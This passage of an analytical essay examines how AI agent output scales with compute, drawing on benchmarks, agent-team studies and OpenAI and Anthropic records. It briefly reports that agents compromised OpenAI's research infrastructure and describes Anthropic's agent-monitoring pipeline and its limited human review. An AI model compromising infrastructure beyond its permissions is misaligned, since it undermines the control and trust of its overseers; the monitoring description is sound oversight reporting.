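A larger token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI had estimated that the frontier time horizon on its cyber tasks, measured with 2.5 million tokens per task, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

As an illustration, suppose that the doubling time of 4.7 months also holds for the past year at the small budget. A trend 60% steeper then doubles the horizon every 2.9 months. Working back from today's 2 and 14 hours gives:

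| Budget per task | Frontier horizon a year earlier | Frontier horizon now | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 20 minutes | 2 hours | 6 times |
| 50 million tokens | 50 minutes | 14 hours | 17 times |

In this example, the larger budget makes the older model's horizon 2.4 times as long and the newer model's 7 times as long. The trend is steeper at 50 million tokens because newer models gain more from the extra compute. A test with a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks where newer models have improved most.

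It is less clear whether newer models get more from each token or just keep improving for longer. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but found little sign of this on the other three benchmarks they analysed. MIRI found no consistent trend in the gain per token, though the largest useful token budget grew over time. Much of the steeper trend could therefore come from newer models still improving at budgets where older ones had stopped.

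The elasticity of output to compute varies between AI models. An estimate from 2025 models probably understates how much extra compute raises output today, at least on tasks like AISI's. Evaluators can also make progress look faster than it is by giving each new model more compute than the last, because the trend then includes the effect of the added compute.

### Many attempts at the same task

Instead of letting one agent run for longer, a firm can have it start the task again from scratch many times and keep a successful attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

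1 − (1 − p)^n

When success is rare, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is at first nearly proportional to the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, going from 10 attempts to 20 raises the overall chance from 9.6% to 18.2%. The gains shrink as attempts accumulate, and going from 200 to 400 raises it only from 87% to 98%.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an early DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues. One attempt per issue solved 15.9% of them, five attempts solved 29.6% and 250 attempts solved 56%. The share solved therefore grew by about 31% with each doubling of attempts up to five, and by about 12% with each doubling after that. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by either of two stronger models, at less than a third of the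 price.

The software issues came with tests that could identify a correct solution. Brown and colleagues also gave a small Llama model mathematics problems without such a check. When they increased the compute a hundredfold, from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they had to choose one answer per problem, by taking the most common one or by using another AI model to score them, the share they got right rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

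Whether repeated attempts are worth paying for therefore depends on how easily a firm can check them. A firm with a reliable automatic test can discard 249 bad attempts with little effort. Without one, somebody has to read them, which adds much more work to the review that already limits output. Even in software, a benchmark's tests may be better than a firm's tests for a new feature, which somebody still has to write.

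Repeated attempts can also use a fixed amount of compute better than one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
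| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The large improvements on the last two benchmarks require someone to recognise the best of ten answers, which is difficult for medical advice and unanswered academic questions. On the first three, ten short runs did better than one long run only near the largest budgets tested, because a short run often ended before the agent made enough progress. Repetition also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

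### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can divide a task and exchange messages instead of working on separate attempts. This can save time, but the agents use tokens to read each other's messages, and each has only part of the information the others have found.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and compute the same. The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Splitting the fixed compute budget left each agent with less compute to reason about the whole plan. Teams without a coordinator also let more of their mistakes through to the final answer.

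Kim and colleagues suggest that a team of agents is likely to help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks and to hurt above that. If so, teams would become less useful for a given kind of work as models improved. The rule is uncertain because their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, and the effect behind the threshold did not pass a stricter test that the researchers ran.

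*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, October 2026) tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It compared a single agent with a team of three, made up of a coordinator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations, the team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. Its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average.

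Part of the loss may come from the team's design. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi planned to fix this and repeat the experiment, but did not run the full repeat. To test whether a shortage of tokens explained the loss, they removed the team's token limit in the two cases where the 45% rule predicted it would win. The team then matched the single agent at best, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

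Other comparisons also tend to favour simpler arrangements. Yang and Shi describe an experiment by Tran and Kiela that compared arrangements at equal budgets. A single agent was the best or tied for the best at every budget except the smallest. In another experiment, automatically designed teams mostly did worse than a method that took the most common of five separate answers, though the teams cost up to ten times as much.

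A team of two agents that does 10% worse than a single agent with the same total tokens could still do more than a single agent with half as many. So a firm that doubles its compute by adding a second agent with the same budget as its first may get more done, though a comparison at equal total budgets doesn't directly measure how much more. The comparison would show that the firm could have done better by giving all the extra tokens to the first agent, unless it needed the work sooner.

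There is less evidence on how large a team should be. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of various sizes build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. Tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency, however, because a firm pays for the total. Eight agents that use 1 million tokens each cost twice as much as two that use 2 million each, so the larger team is worth the extra money only if it builds a better application or finishes sooner.

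### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used far more agents than any of these experiments when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

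The same project solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, with nearly 100 agents in about 50 hours. If all the agents in both groups ran throughout, Navier–Stokes took about 880,000 agent-hours, nearly 180 times the roughly 5,000 for Euler. The comparison doesn't show what the extra agents contributed, because the problems and conditions differed. OpenAI gave the Navier–Stokes agents the Euler solution to build on and switched them to a better version of the model when one became available.

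People also contributed, and their effect would be hard to separate from that of the number of agents. OpenAI's researchers started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, then moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result made it look promising. They encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and used Codex to collect the most useful findings and pass them between groups. Without this direction, the same number of agents might have spent much longer on approaches that other groups had already found useless.

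OpenAI says its groups varied in size but does not report how far the smaller ones got on Navier–Stokes. A group of 1,000 agents might have taken ten times as long, taken about the same time, or never succeeded, and these possibilities imply very different returns to compute.

The problem did suit large swarms in one way, because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI took another 17 hours to produce a version in Lean, a proof language that lets a computer check each line. Ten thousand agents can pursue thousands of bad ideas without much harm if a reliable check catches them before anyone relies on the result. A swarm writing a corporate strategy would produce just as many bad ideas and have no comparable way to eliminate them.

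### More effort on each task, or more tasks

These experiments put more compute into a fixed set of tasks. A firm with other work waiting has a better option. Suppose it has 1,000 similar software tasks, and agents solve half of those they attempt with 1 million tokens each. With 100 million tokens, the firm attempts 100 tasks and completes 50. If its budget then rises to a billion tokens, it can choose between:

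- giving the same 100 tasks 10 million tokens each, which at AISI's 25% improvement would complete about 62;
- giving all 1,000 tasks 1 million tokens each, which would complete 500.

When extra compute is used to attempt more tasks, output rises in proportion, because the agents never have to read or wait for each other's work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also distinguishes this from spending more inference compute on a single task, for which it reports sharply diminishing returns.

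The proportional gain also depends on a reliable way to check the work, because half of the 1,000 pieces the agents return are wrong. If people have to find the 500 good ones, review limits output again.

Tasks must also stay similar as the firm works through them. In *Beyond Task Success*, failed runs typically took about twice as many rounds as successful ones. A firm that moves on to harder tasks will therefore complete fewer of them and pay more for each failure than for each success. Stopping long runs early would save tokens, but the firm would lose some of the tasks that agents solve only after 10 million tokens or more.

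Returns to compute are much further from proportional when agents can't divide or check the work, as with a plan whose steps depend on each other, a conversation with one customer, or medical advice. Extra compute can still be worth buying when the percentage gain is small. The firm in the example above pays ten times as much to complete 12 more of its first 100 tasks, which would be well worth the price if one of those 12 were a proof that mathematicians had sought for 90 years.

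## What company records show about agents and staff

Company records reflect the human limits that benchmark experiments leave out. But companies buy chips, adopt better models, hire people and change their rules all at once, so the records can't isolate the effect of doubling compute. The most detailed records come from OpenAI and Anthropic, where researchers use the companies' own agents heavily.

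### Agent time and human help at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour day a person worked. The ratio was below 1 before June, so it at least tripled in under three months.

This figure measures how long agents run, not what they produce. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless took it to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day people work.

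Agent use at OpenAI is very uneven. The company reports that its median researcher used more than $600 of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Both figures use API prices, which outside customers pay to connect their own software to a model, so they don't show what the work cost OpenAI. "Researcher" includes everyone in the research organisation, even managers and the people who build its infrastructure. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for speedrun contributors, an eight-hour day of human work costs $1,200. At API prices, the median researcher's daily agent work therefore cost about half as much as a day of human work, and the 90th-percentile researcher's nearly six times as much.

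In November, OpenAI published a follow-up on where agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, and that top researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. Twice as many agents could probably watch twice as many training runs. But a team that needed complex inference code would get about three failed attempts for each success, and someone would have to sort through them.

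People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, leaving out those with an unclear outcome. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took. Ten minutes of advice on a six-hour task would leave one person free to direct dozens of agents, whereas three hours would leave little gain over doing the work by hand. The six-month average also hides any recent decline in how often people intervened, and success rates generally rose between January and July.

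The evidence that agents are replacing human work is clearer in technical support. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, and attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. This saved some staff time, but OpenAI gave the staff other work instead of reducing its headcount.

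### 124 times the tokens and 1.6 times the experiments

Naam comes closest to comparing inputs with results, reporting that tokens per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. OpenAI's September text gives neither number, so both appear to be Naam's readings of the company's charts. The text does support an increase in both. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and experiments per active experimenter were at their highest in August since tracking began in January 2025.

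The larger figure is also about what monthly doubling would produce. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the researchers' use in dollars at API prices. Seven doublings, from January to August, would multiply use by 128.

If the elasticity was constant throughout, it was

e = ln(1.6) / ln(124) ≈ 0.1

Each doubling of tokens would then be associated with about 7% more experiments. For several reasons, the tokens may not have caused this increase, so the figure is weaker evidence than it looks that returns to agents fall off quickly.

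OpenAI's compute for experiments also grew, and the company notes that its available compute has increased significantly since 2025. If chips had been the only limit on experiments, the extra chips could explain the whole 1.6-fold rise without any contribution from agents. If each experiment got larger, though, a count of experiments could greatly understate how much work researchers did.

The two figures may also cover different groups of people. OpenAI counts experiments per *active experimenter*, which leaves out anyone who ran none. If agents made experiments easier to set up and the number of people running them grew by 50%, total experiments would have risen 2.4-fold. With the same number of researchers overall, the elasticity would then be 0.18.

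Researchers also changed what they used agents for. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent work. By August that category had grown, but so had others, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. An agent that catches a failing training run early can save a lot of chip time without increasing the number of experiments.

More importantly, agents did so little in January that a constant elasticity may be the wrong model. For example, people in a laboratory might run 200 experiments a week by themselves, and agents might add one. If agents' experiments rise in proportion to tokens, a 124-fold increase in tokens would raise the agents' share to 124 experiments and the total from 201 to 324, or 1.6 times as many. Doubling tokens from there would add another 124 experiments, or 38%.

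| Explanation for the 1.6-fold rise | Extra experiments from the next doubling of tokens |
|---|---|
| More chips for experiments account for all of it | 0% |
| Elasticity to tokens was constant | 7% |
| Agents add experiments in proportion to tokens | 38% |

In the last case, returns to agents haven't fallen, and the overall increase is small only because agents started from almost nothing. The laboratory would eventually run short of chips for these experiments, but Naam's two numbers can't show whether it is close to that point.

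Cunningham's rule for spending gives another reason to doubt the constant elasticity. At the best level of spending, the value of agents' work is its cost divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, a researcher who uses $7,000 of agent work a day would have to get $70,000 of value from it, or about $17 million over a working year. That is possible at a company where a small improvement in training can save a great deal of money on chips. It seems at least as likely that the elasticity is higher, or that heavy users keep spending well past the point where another dollar of tokens produces a dollar of value. OpenAI's actual cost may also be much lower than the API price.

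Even a reliable elasticity for the number of experiments would not measure the elasticity of research progress. When experiments become easy to launch, people may launch some they would once have rejected as unpromising. They may also use agents to design one good experiment instead of ten poor ones, so progress speeds up while the number of experiments falls. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures do. Agents still spend only a minimal share of their tokens on high-level planning, so people still make most of the choices about which experiments are worth running.

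### When OpenAI restricted its best models

OpenAI changed its researchers' permissions twice in the summer of 2026 but kept the same chips. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that supplied training runs with containers, which are isolated environments for running software, and later restored it with many more restrictions. Compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

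The restriction of 7 August applied only to Astra-class models. In the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. According to OpenAI, the increase offset about 85% of the fall.

These three numbers are enough to work out the shares that OpenAI doesn't state. For a 17.2% rise to replace 85% of a 59.2% fall, the other models must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra:

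| Share of the original chip allocation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5% | 10.4% |
| Other models | 74.5% | 87.3% |
| Total | 100% | 97.7% |

About 15% of the chips left Astra within a week, and researchers found other uses for most of them in the same kind of work. In July, the restrictions had covered a service that all such training used, and much of the compute could not be moved to similar work. Permissions can therefore leave chips idle or only shift them to other work, depending on whether researchers still have a permitted use for them.

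The allocation data don't measure what the moved chips achieved, so they can't show how much output the laboratory lost. The laboratory lost about 2% of its output from these workloads if an hour of chip time was worth as much on other models as on Astra, and about 14% if it was worth only half as much.

The real loss was probably smaller than a comparison with normal conditions suggests, because most Astra runs between 20 July and 6 August, measured by chips, were tests of the new safety and security measures. The data also include chips used to train and test models, so they don't show how much less researchers used Astra as an agent.

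Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. The restrictions may have done little harm, but they may also have helped produce the record. If experiments on other models need fewer chips than experiments on Astra, moving chips away from Astra raises the number of experiments even when each one is worth less. This is another reason to be careful with Naam's 1.6-fold figure.

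### How much of Anthropic's research agents do

Anthropic publishes the share of its work that AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers AI's part in research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude, the company's AI model, investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded that work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

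By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March and describe the work Claude led as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

The increase is striking, but the exact figure is uncertain because a model graded work done by copies of itself and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high number. The tasks also come from a month when staff were already using agents heavily, so they may include some that staff would not have taken on without agents.

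A share of the work also doesn't measure how much more gets done. Suppose the 26% is a share of staff time, and Claude now does that part with no human effort. The same staff could then complete 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. For their output to double, agents would also have to make them about 1.5 times as fast at everything else.

That roughly matches Anthropic's own estimate. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

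The figures for code are much higher. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to The Decoder, engineers were also producing eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and one employee had written none by hand for about five months. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Agents can write longer programs than a person would, and unneeded code still adds to the total.

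How much faster research gets when people work faster is itself in dispute. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by making its staff more productive would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses the effect of the company's Mythos model, takes this to mean a speed-up of around 40-fold and argues that far less would be enough. Its author guesses about fivefold, and thinks that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, would put it at around eightfold. With a constant elasticity, each of these estimates also implies what a fourfold speed-up of staff would do:

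| Whose estimate | Speed-up of staff needed to double progress | Elasticity of progress to staff speed | Progress if staff work four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands it | 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |

All three results are below 2, so they are all consistent with Anthropic's statement that research has not doubled in speed. But the differences between them matter a great deal for the next few years. If agents made staff 20 times as fast, progress would be 1.8 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 3.6 times as fast on Redwood's. None of these elasticities is for compute, because nobody has shown how many chips it takes to double staff speed.

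Anthropic's monitoring of its agents for dangerous behaviour shows one kind of human work that needn't grow with compute. In August its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. If the company doubled its agents, it could still send 50 transcripts a week to the same reviewers, but they would see a smaller fraction of what the agents did and might be more likely to miss something. The monitoring also doesn't assess the quality of the research, which someone still has to judge.

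Outsiders can't test most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

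Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running agents. Those figures would show how the mix of inputs changes from year to year. Estimating the return to each input would also require a measure of progress.

### Whether firms that spend more on AI employ fewer people

A study of 21,559 US firms found that those spending the most on AI added staff, whereas one might expect them to shrink if compute were replacing headcount. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, matched firms' spending to their employment records. According to Kilo, a company that makes a coding agent, the firms with the largest AI investments increased their headcount by 10% over the two years after they adopted AI, and their entry-level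 hiring by 12%. Firms that adopted AI lightly had no significant change.

AI may not have caused the hiring. A start-up that has just raised $50 million will probably hire engineers and buy AI subscriptions in the same year, and would have hired most of those engineers without AI. Fast-growing industries such as software also adopted AI early. If the study ranked firms by total AI spending, some of the link would be automatic, because a firm that adds employees has to buy more subscriptions. The data might also leave out firms that failed within the two years.

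Selection would be a less convincing explanation if heavy and light adopters had grown at the same rate before the heavy adopters bought AI and diverged only afterward. Comparing firms of the same age, size and industry would also help, but it wouldn't account for firms that spent more on everything, including AI, because they had a good year.

Many of the firms in the study must have adopted AI before coding agents were in wide use, because the study needs two years of records after adoption to measure two years of growth. Anthropic launched Claude Code only in February 2025. The results therefore reflect chatbots and early writing or coding assistants, which need a person at the keyboard, more than agents that can work for hours alone.

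If AI did cause the 10% growth in staff, that would be evidence against the forecast that firms will soon stop needing people, but not against the claim that output scales with compute. A firm whose staff grew by 10% while its output doubled would be producing 82% more per employee. If its output also grew by 10%, it would be producing no more per employee than before. Distinguishing these cases requires a measure of output, because the headcount figures are the same in both.

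Kilo's explanation is that AI makes firms more ambitious. A firm that uses AI to research potential customers can serve more of them, so it hires more salespeople to close the deals. This is plausible and matches the earlier example of a firm that still has reason to hire when its output rises with compute. But Kilo sells AI tools to companies, so it has a reason to reassure them.

A survey of 1,640 companies by Box, a business software firm, found similar expectations. Kilo reports that 58% of the companies expected their headcount to rise over the next three years, compared with 79% of those furthest ahead with AI. Only 9% said agents were mainly eliminating roles today. Managers' plans are weak evidence of what will happen, because few managers can know what agents will be able to do in three years. Confident, growing companies may also be more likely to describe themselves as advanced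 users of AI.

AI spending is also an unreliable measure of how much AI a firm uses. When GitHub began charging for its Copilot coding assistant by usage, some firms' bills rose from tens of dollars per developer to thousands. Coinbase cut its AI spending nearly in half while its token use kept rising. A study that ranked firms by their AI bills could therefore count Coinbase as cutting back on AI when it was using more.

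## Separating better models from wider deployment

A firm's output may have grown because it ran more agents or because it ran the same number with a better model, and even a perfect record of how much AI it used wouldn't show which. A forecast that labour will grow with the supply of chips depends on separating these causes, because only the growth from running more agents comes directly from chips.

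One can write a company's AI output as a product of four factors:

output = chips × tokens per chip × share of tokens spent on real work × accepted work per token

The last factor counts only the tokens spent on real work, so the equation is true by definition. Real work leaves out demonstrations, abandoned runs and jobs that another agent has already done. Suppose that an imaginary company has the following year:

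| Factor | Change over the year | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.5 times | The company buys more |
| Tokens per chip | 2 times | Newer chips and better software for running models |
| Share spent on real work | 1.2 times | Staff experiment less, and the share rises from 50% to 60% |
| Accepted work per token | 2 times | A better model |

Its output is 2.5 × 2 × 1.2 × 2 = 12 times what it was. Output would still have risen sixfold without the better model, and someone looking only at the total could easily mistake that sixfold rise for progress in AI.

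Ability can also rise while output stays the same. If a new model does twice as much accepted work per token but is so large that each chip produces half as many tokens, a firm with the same number of chips completes no more work than before. A model may also improve at jobs that a firm doesn't have or won't let agents do. Accepted work per token is itself an imperfect measure of ability, because it also rises when a firm gives agents easier jobs, opens more of its data to them or lowers its standard for accepting work.

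### A slope of 2.7 from an elasticity of 1

Doubling the imaginary company's chips, with the other three factors fixed, would double its output, so the true elasticity of output to compute is 1. An analyst who had only the totals would compare a 12-fold rise in output with a 2.5-fold rise in chips and get

ln(12) / ln(2.5) ≈ 2.7

More years of data wouldn't help. If every factor kept growing at its current rate, the points on a logarithmic chart would lie exactly on a line with a slope of 2.7, and the analyst might take the perfect fit as confirmation. The other three factors together raise output 4.8-fold a year, enough to produce a slope of 1.7 even if the extra chips contributed nothing.

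Economists call this an identification problem. When several causes grow together at steady rates, their combined effect is easy to measure, but it is impossible to tell from historical data how much each contributed.

### Compute and time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) address the same problem for AI progress in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading models on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments also grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. Compute could have caused all this progress, but so could anything else that grew steadily over those years, including the number of researchers.

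To get further, Whitfill and colleagues add a model of where progress comes from:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A measures how good the training methods are, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. E is the compute used for experiments, which improve the methods. λ sets how strongly the pace of improvement responds to experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

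When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of total compute, then

growth of Y = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth of total compute

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon to training compute with the methods fixed. Both growth rates were constant, so γ must have been constant too. If that continues and compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will also grow half as fast.

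This result depends heavily on the assumption that only experiments improve the methods, however many people or AI agents work on them. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software. In an appendix they add human researchers and find that the equation for past growth stays the same if staff and compute grew at similar rates. But the two versions give different forecasts. For example, suppose λ/β is 1 and research depends equally on people and compute. If compute stopped growing while the number of researchers kept rising as before, the time horizon would keep growing at a quarter of its old rate, whereas it would stop growing in the version without researchers.

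Some of Whitfill and colleagues' evidence comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with different amounts of compute but almost the same methods. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. After allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't regard the result as decisive.

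OpenAI's spending projections at the time implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, the model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The assumption that labour doesn't matter has become harder to defend since 2025, because agents now do a growing share of AI research. These results concern how training compute affects ability, so they don't show how much more work a firm gets from running additional copies of one model.

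### Tokens, hours and lines of code

Estimating the effect of chips on output also requires a measure of output, and the quantities that companies count most readily are poor measures. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* points out that a million tokens can produce anything from junk to a decision that changes a company's strategy. Token counts can even fall as models improve, since a better model may finish the same job with fewer tokens. They are less reliable still when a company sets its staff targets for using AI, because an employee can meet such a target by having an agent summarise documents that nobody will read.

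Agent-hours have a similar fault. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode that runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. A company that switched all its agents to fast mode would, at full speed, record 60% fewer agent-hours for the same work, at twice the cost.

Lines of code measure how long a program is, which has little to do with how useful it is. An agent that fixes a fault by deleting 300 unnecessary lines has done useful work, but its output measured in lines would be negative.

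### Revenue and GDP

Revenue is a useful measure because it counts only work that someone thought was worth paying for. But it is price multiplied by quantity, and AI can cut prices enormously. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a simple will, whose price fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years and which AI can now draft for about 50 cents. If a hundred times as many people had wills drafted at the new price, total revenue from wills would still fall by two-thirds.

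Gross domestic product (GDP) is supposed to correct for price changes, but for many services statisticians have no physical unit to count. They estimate the quantity of legal work by dividing what people spend on lawyers by an index of lawyers' prices. When AI takes over simple wills, spending on lawyers falls. The average price of the remaining work may also rise, because lawyers keep the difficult cases. Both changes lower the estimated quantity of legal work, even when people have more wills.

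SemiAnalysis overstates the problem in another example. A firm replaces a $10,000 human-resources service from an outside supplier with $10 of tokens, and SemiAnalysis concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990. That would be right if a household had bought the service, but GDP leaves out what one firm buys from another as an input. The supplier loses $10,000, the AI company gains $10, and the buyer has $9,990 more after paying its costs. If the buyer charges its own customers the same as before, GDP doesn't change.

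Work that nobody would have paid a person to do is harder to value. If the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, a firm may order one before every project. GDP would then include a few dollars of tokens at most. Counting every review at $2,000 would be too high, because the firm had already decided that most of them weren't worth that much. Those reviews are worth somewhere between $2 and $2,000 each, but we can't work out the exact value from the firm's bill.

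Official statistics can also credit AI to the wrong industry. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, explain that when a hospital rents AI through the cloud, the accounts treat the rent as an ordinary purchase and assign the underlying capital to the cloud company. This understates AI capital in the industries that use it and overstates the income from it in those that supply it. The two errors roughly cancel across the whole economy, but they would distort a study that compares industries.

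### Adjusting for falling prices

One way to measure output is to divide revenue by a quality-adjusted price index, but it is hard to decide what counts as the same product when the models keep changing.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. They combined test results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and looked at the models that offered the best scores for their cost. The cost of running the test fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year for a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it was based on so few models that the cost might not have fallen at all.

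Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, setting a new record costs ten times as much.

They also use prices to separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending. Controlling for the cost of running the test roughly halved the rate at which GPQA Diamond scores improved among the models with the best value for money. In mathematics and software, it reduced the rate of improvement by only about 15% to 20%. The same adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set records, so the GPQA result is less certain than it looks.

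The price of AI can fall because models become more efficient, because competition forces developers to accept lower profits, or because hardware gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues account for the last two by using models whose weights anyone can download, which leave little room for a large markup, and by dividing out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Only this improvement lets a firm do more of the same work with the same chips.

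Bontadini and colleagues instead follow the prices of the newest leading models. A million tokens cost $45 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and $21 three years later. The fitted trend falls 24.5% a year. Dividing each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index gives a fall of 38.5% a year, with a 95% interval from 14% to 56%.

That adjustment is fragile. Bontadini and colleagues report that the price of a token of constant capability fell to about $8. But the growth rates they cite imply that the capability score rose from about 119 to 156, and with those scores their formula gives $16. The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, since Epoch AI set it by giving two models scores of 130 and 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the score would have risen from about 19 to 56, and the same formula would give about $7.

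The choice of index matters a great deal. Suppose that an AI company's revenue triples in a year:

| How prices changed over the year | Implied growth in output |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3 times |
| Posted token prices fell 24.5% | 4 times |
| Prices adjusted for capability fell 38.5% | 4.9 times |
| The cost of a fixed benchmark score fell 5-fold | 15 times |
| The cost of a fixed benchmark score fell 10-fold | 30 times |

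If the company's chips also tripled, the elasticity estimated from these numbers would range from 1 to about 3. The figures based on a fixed score apply to a customer who keeps buying the same work at the lowest price. They overstate the growth in output if customers mostly buy newer models for harder work, whose cost has fallen less or risen.

### The cost of an accepted result

A firm can avoid many of these problems by asking what it pays for each piece of work that meets its standard. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this for a model m and a problem p as

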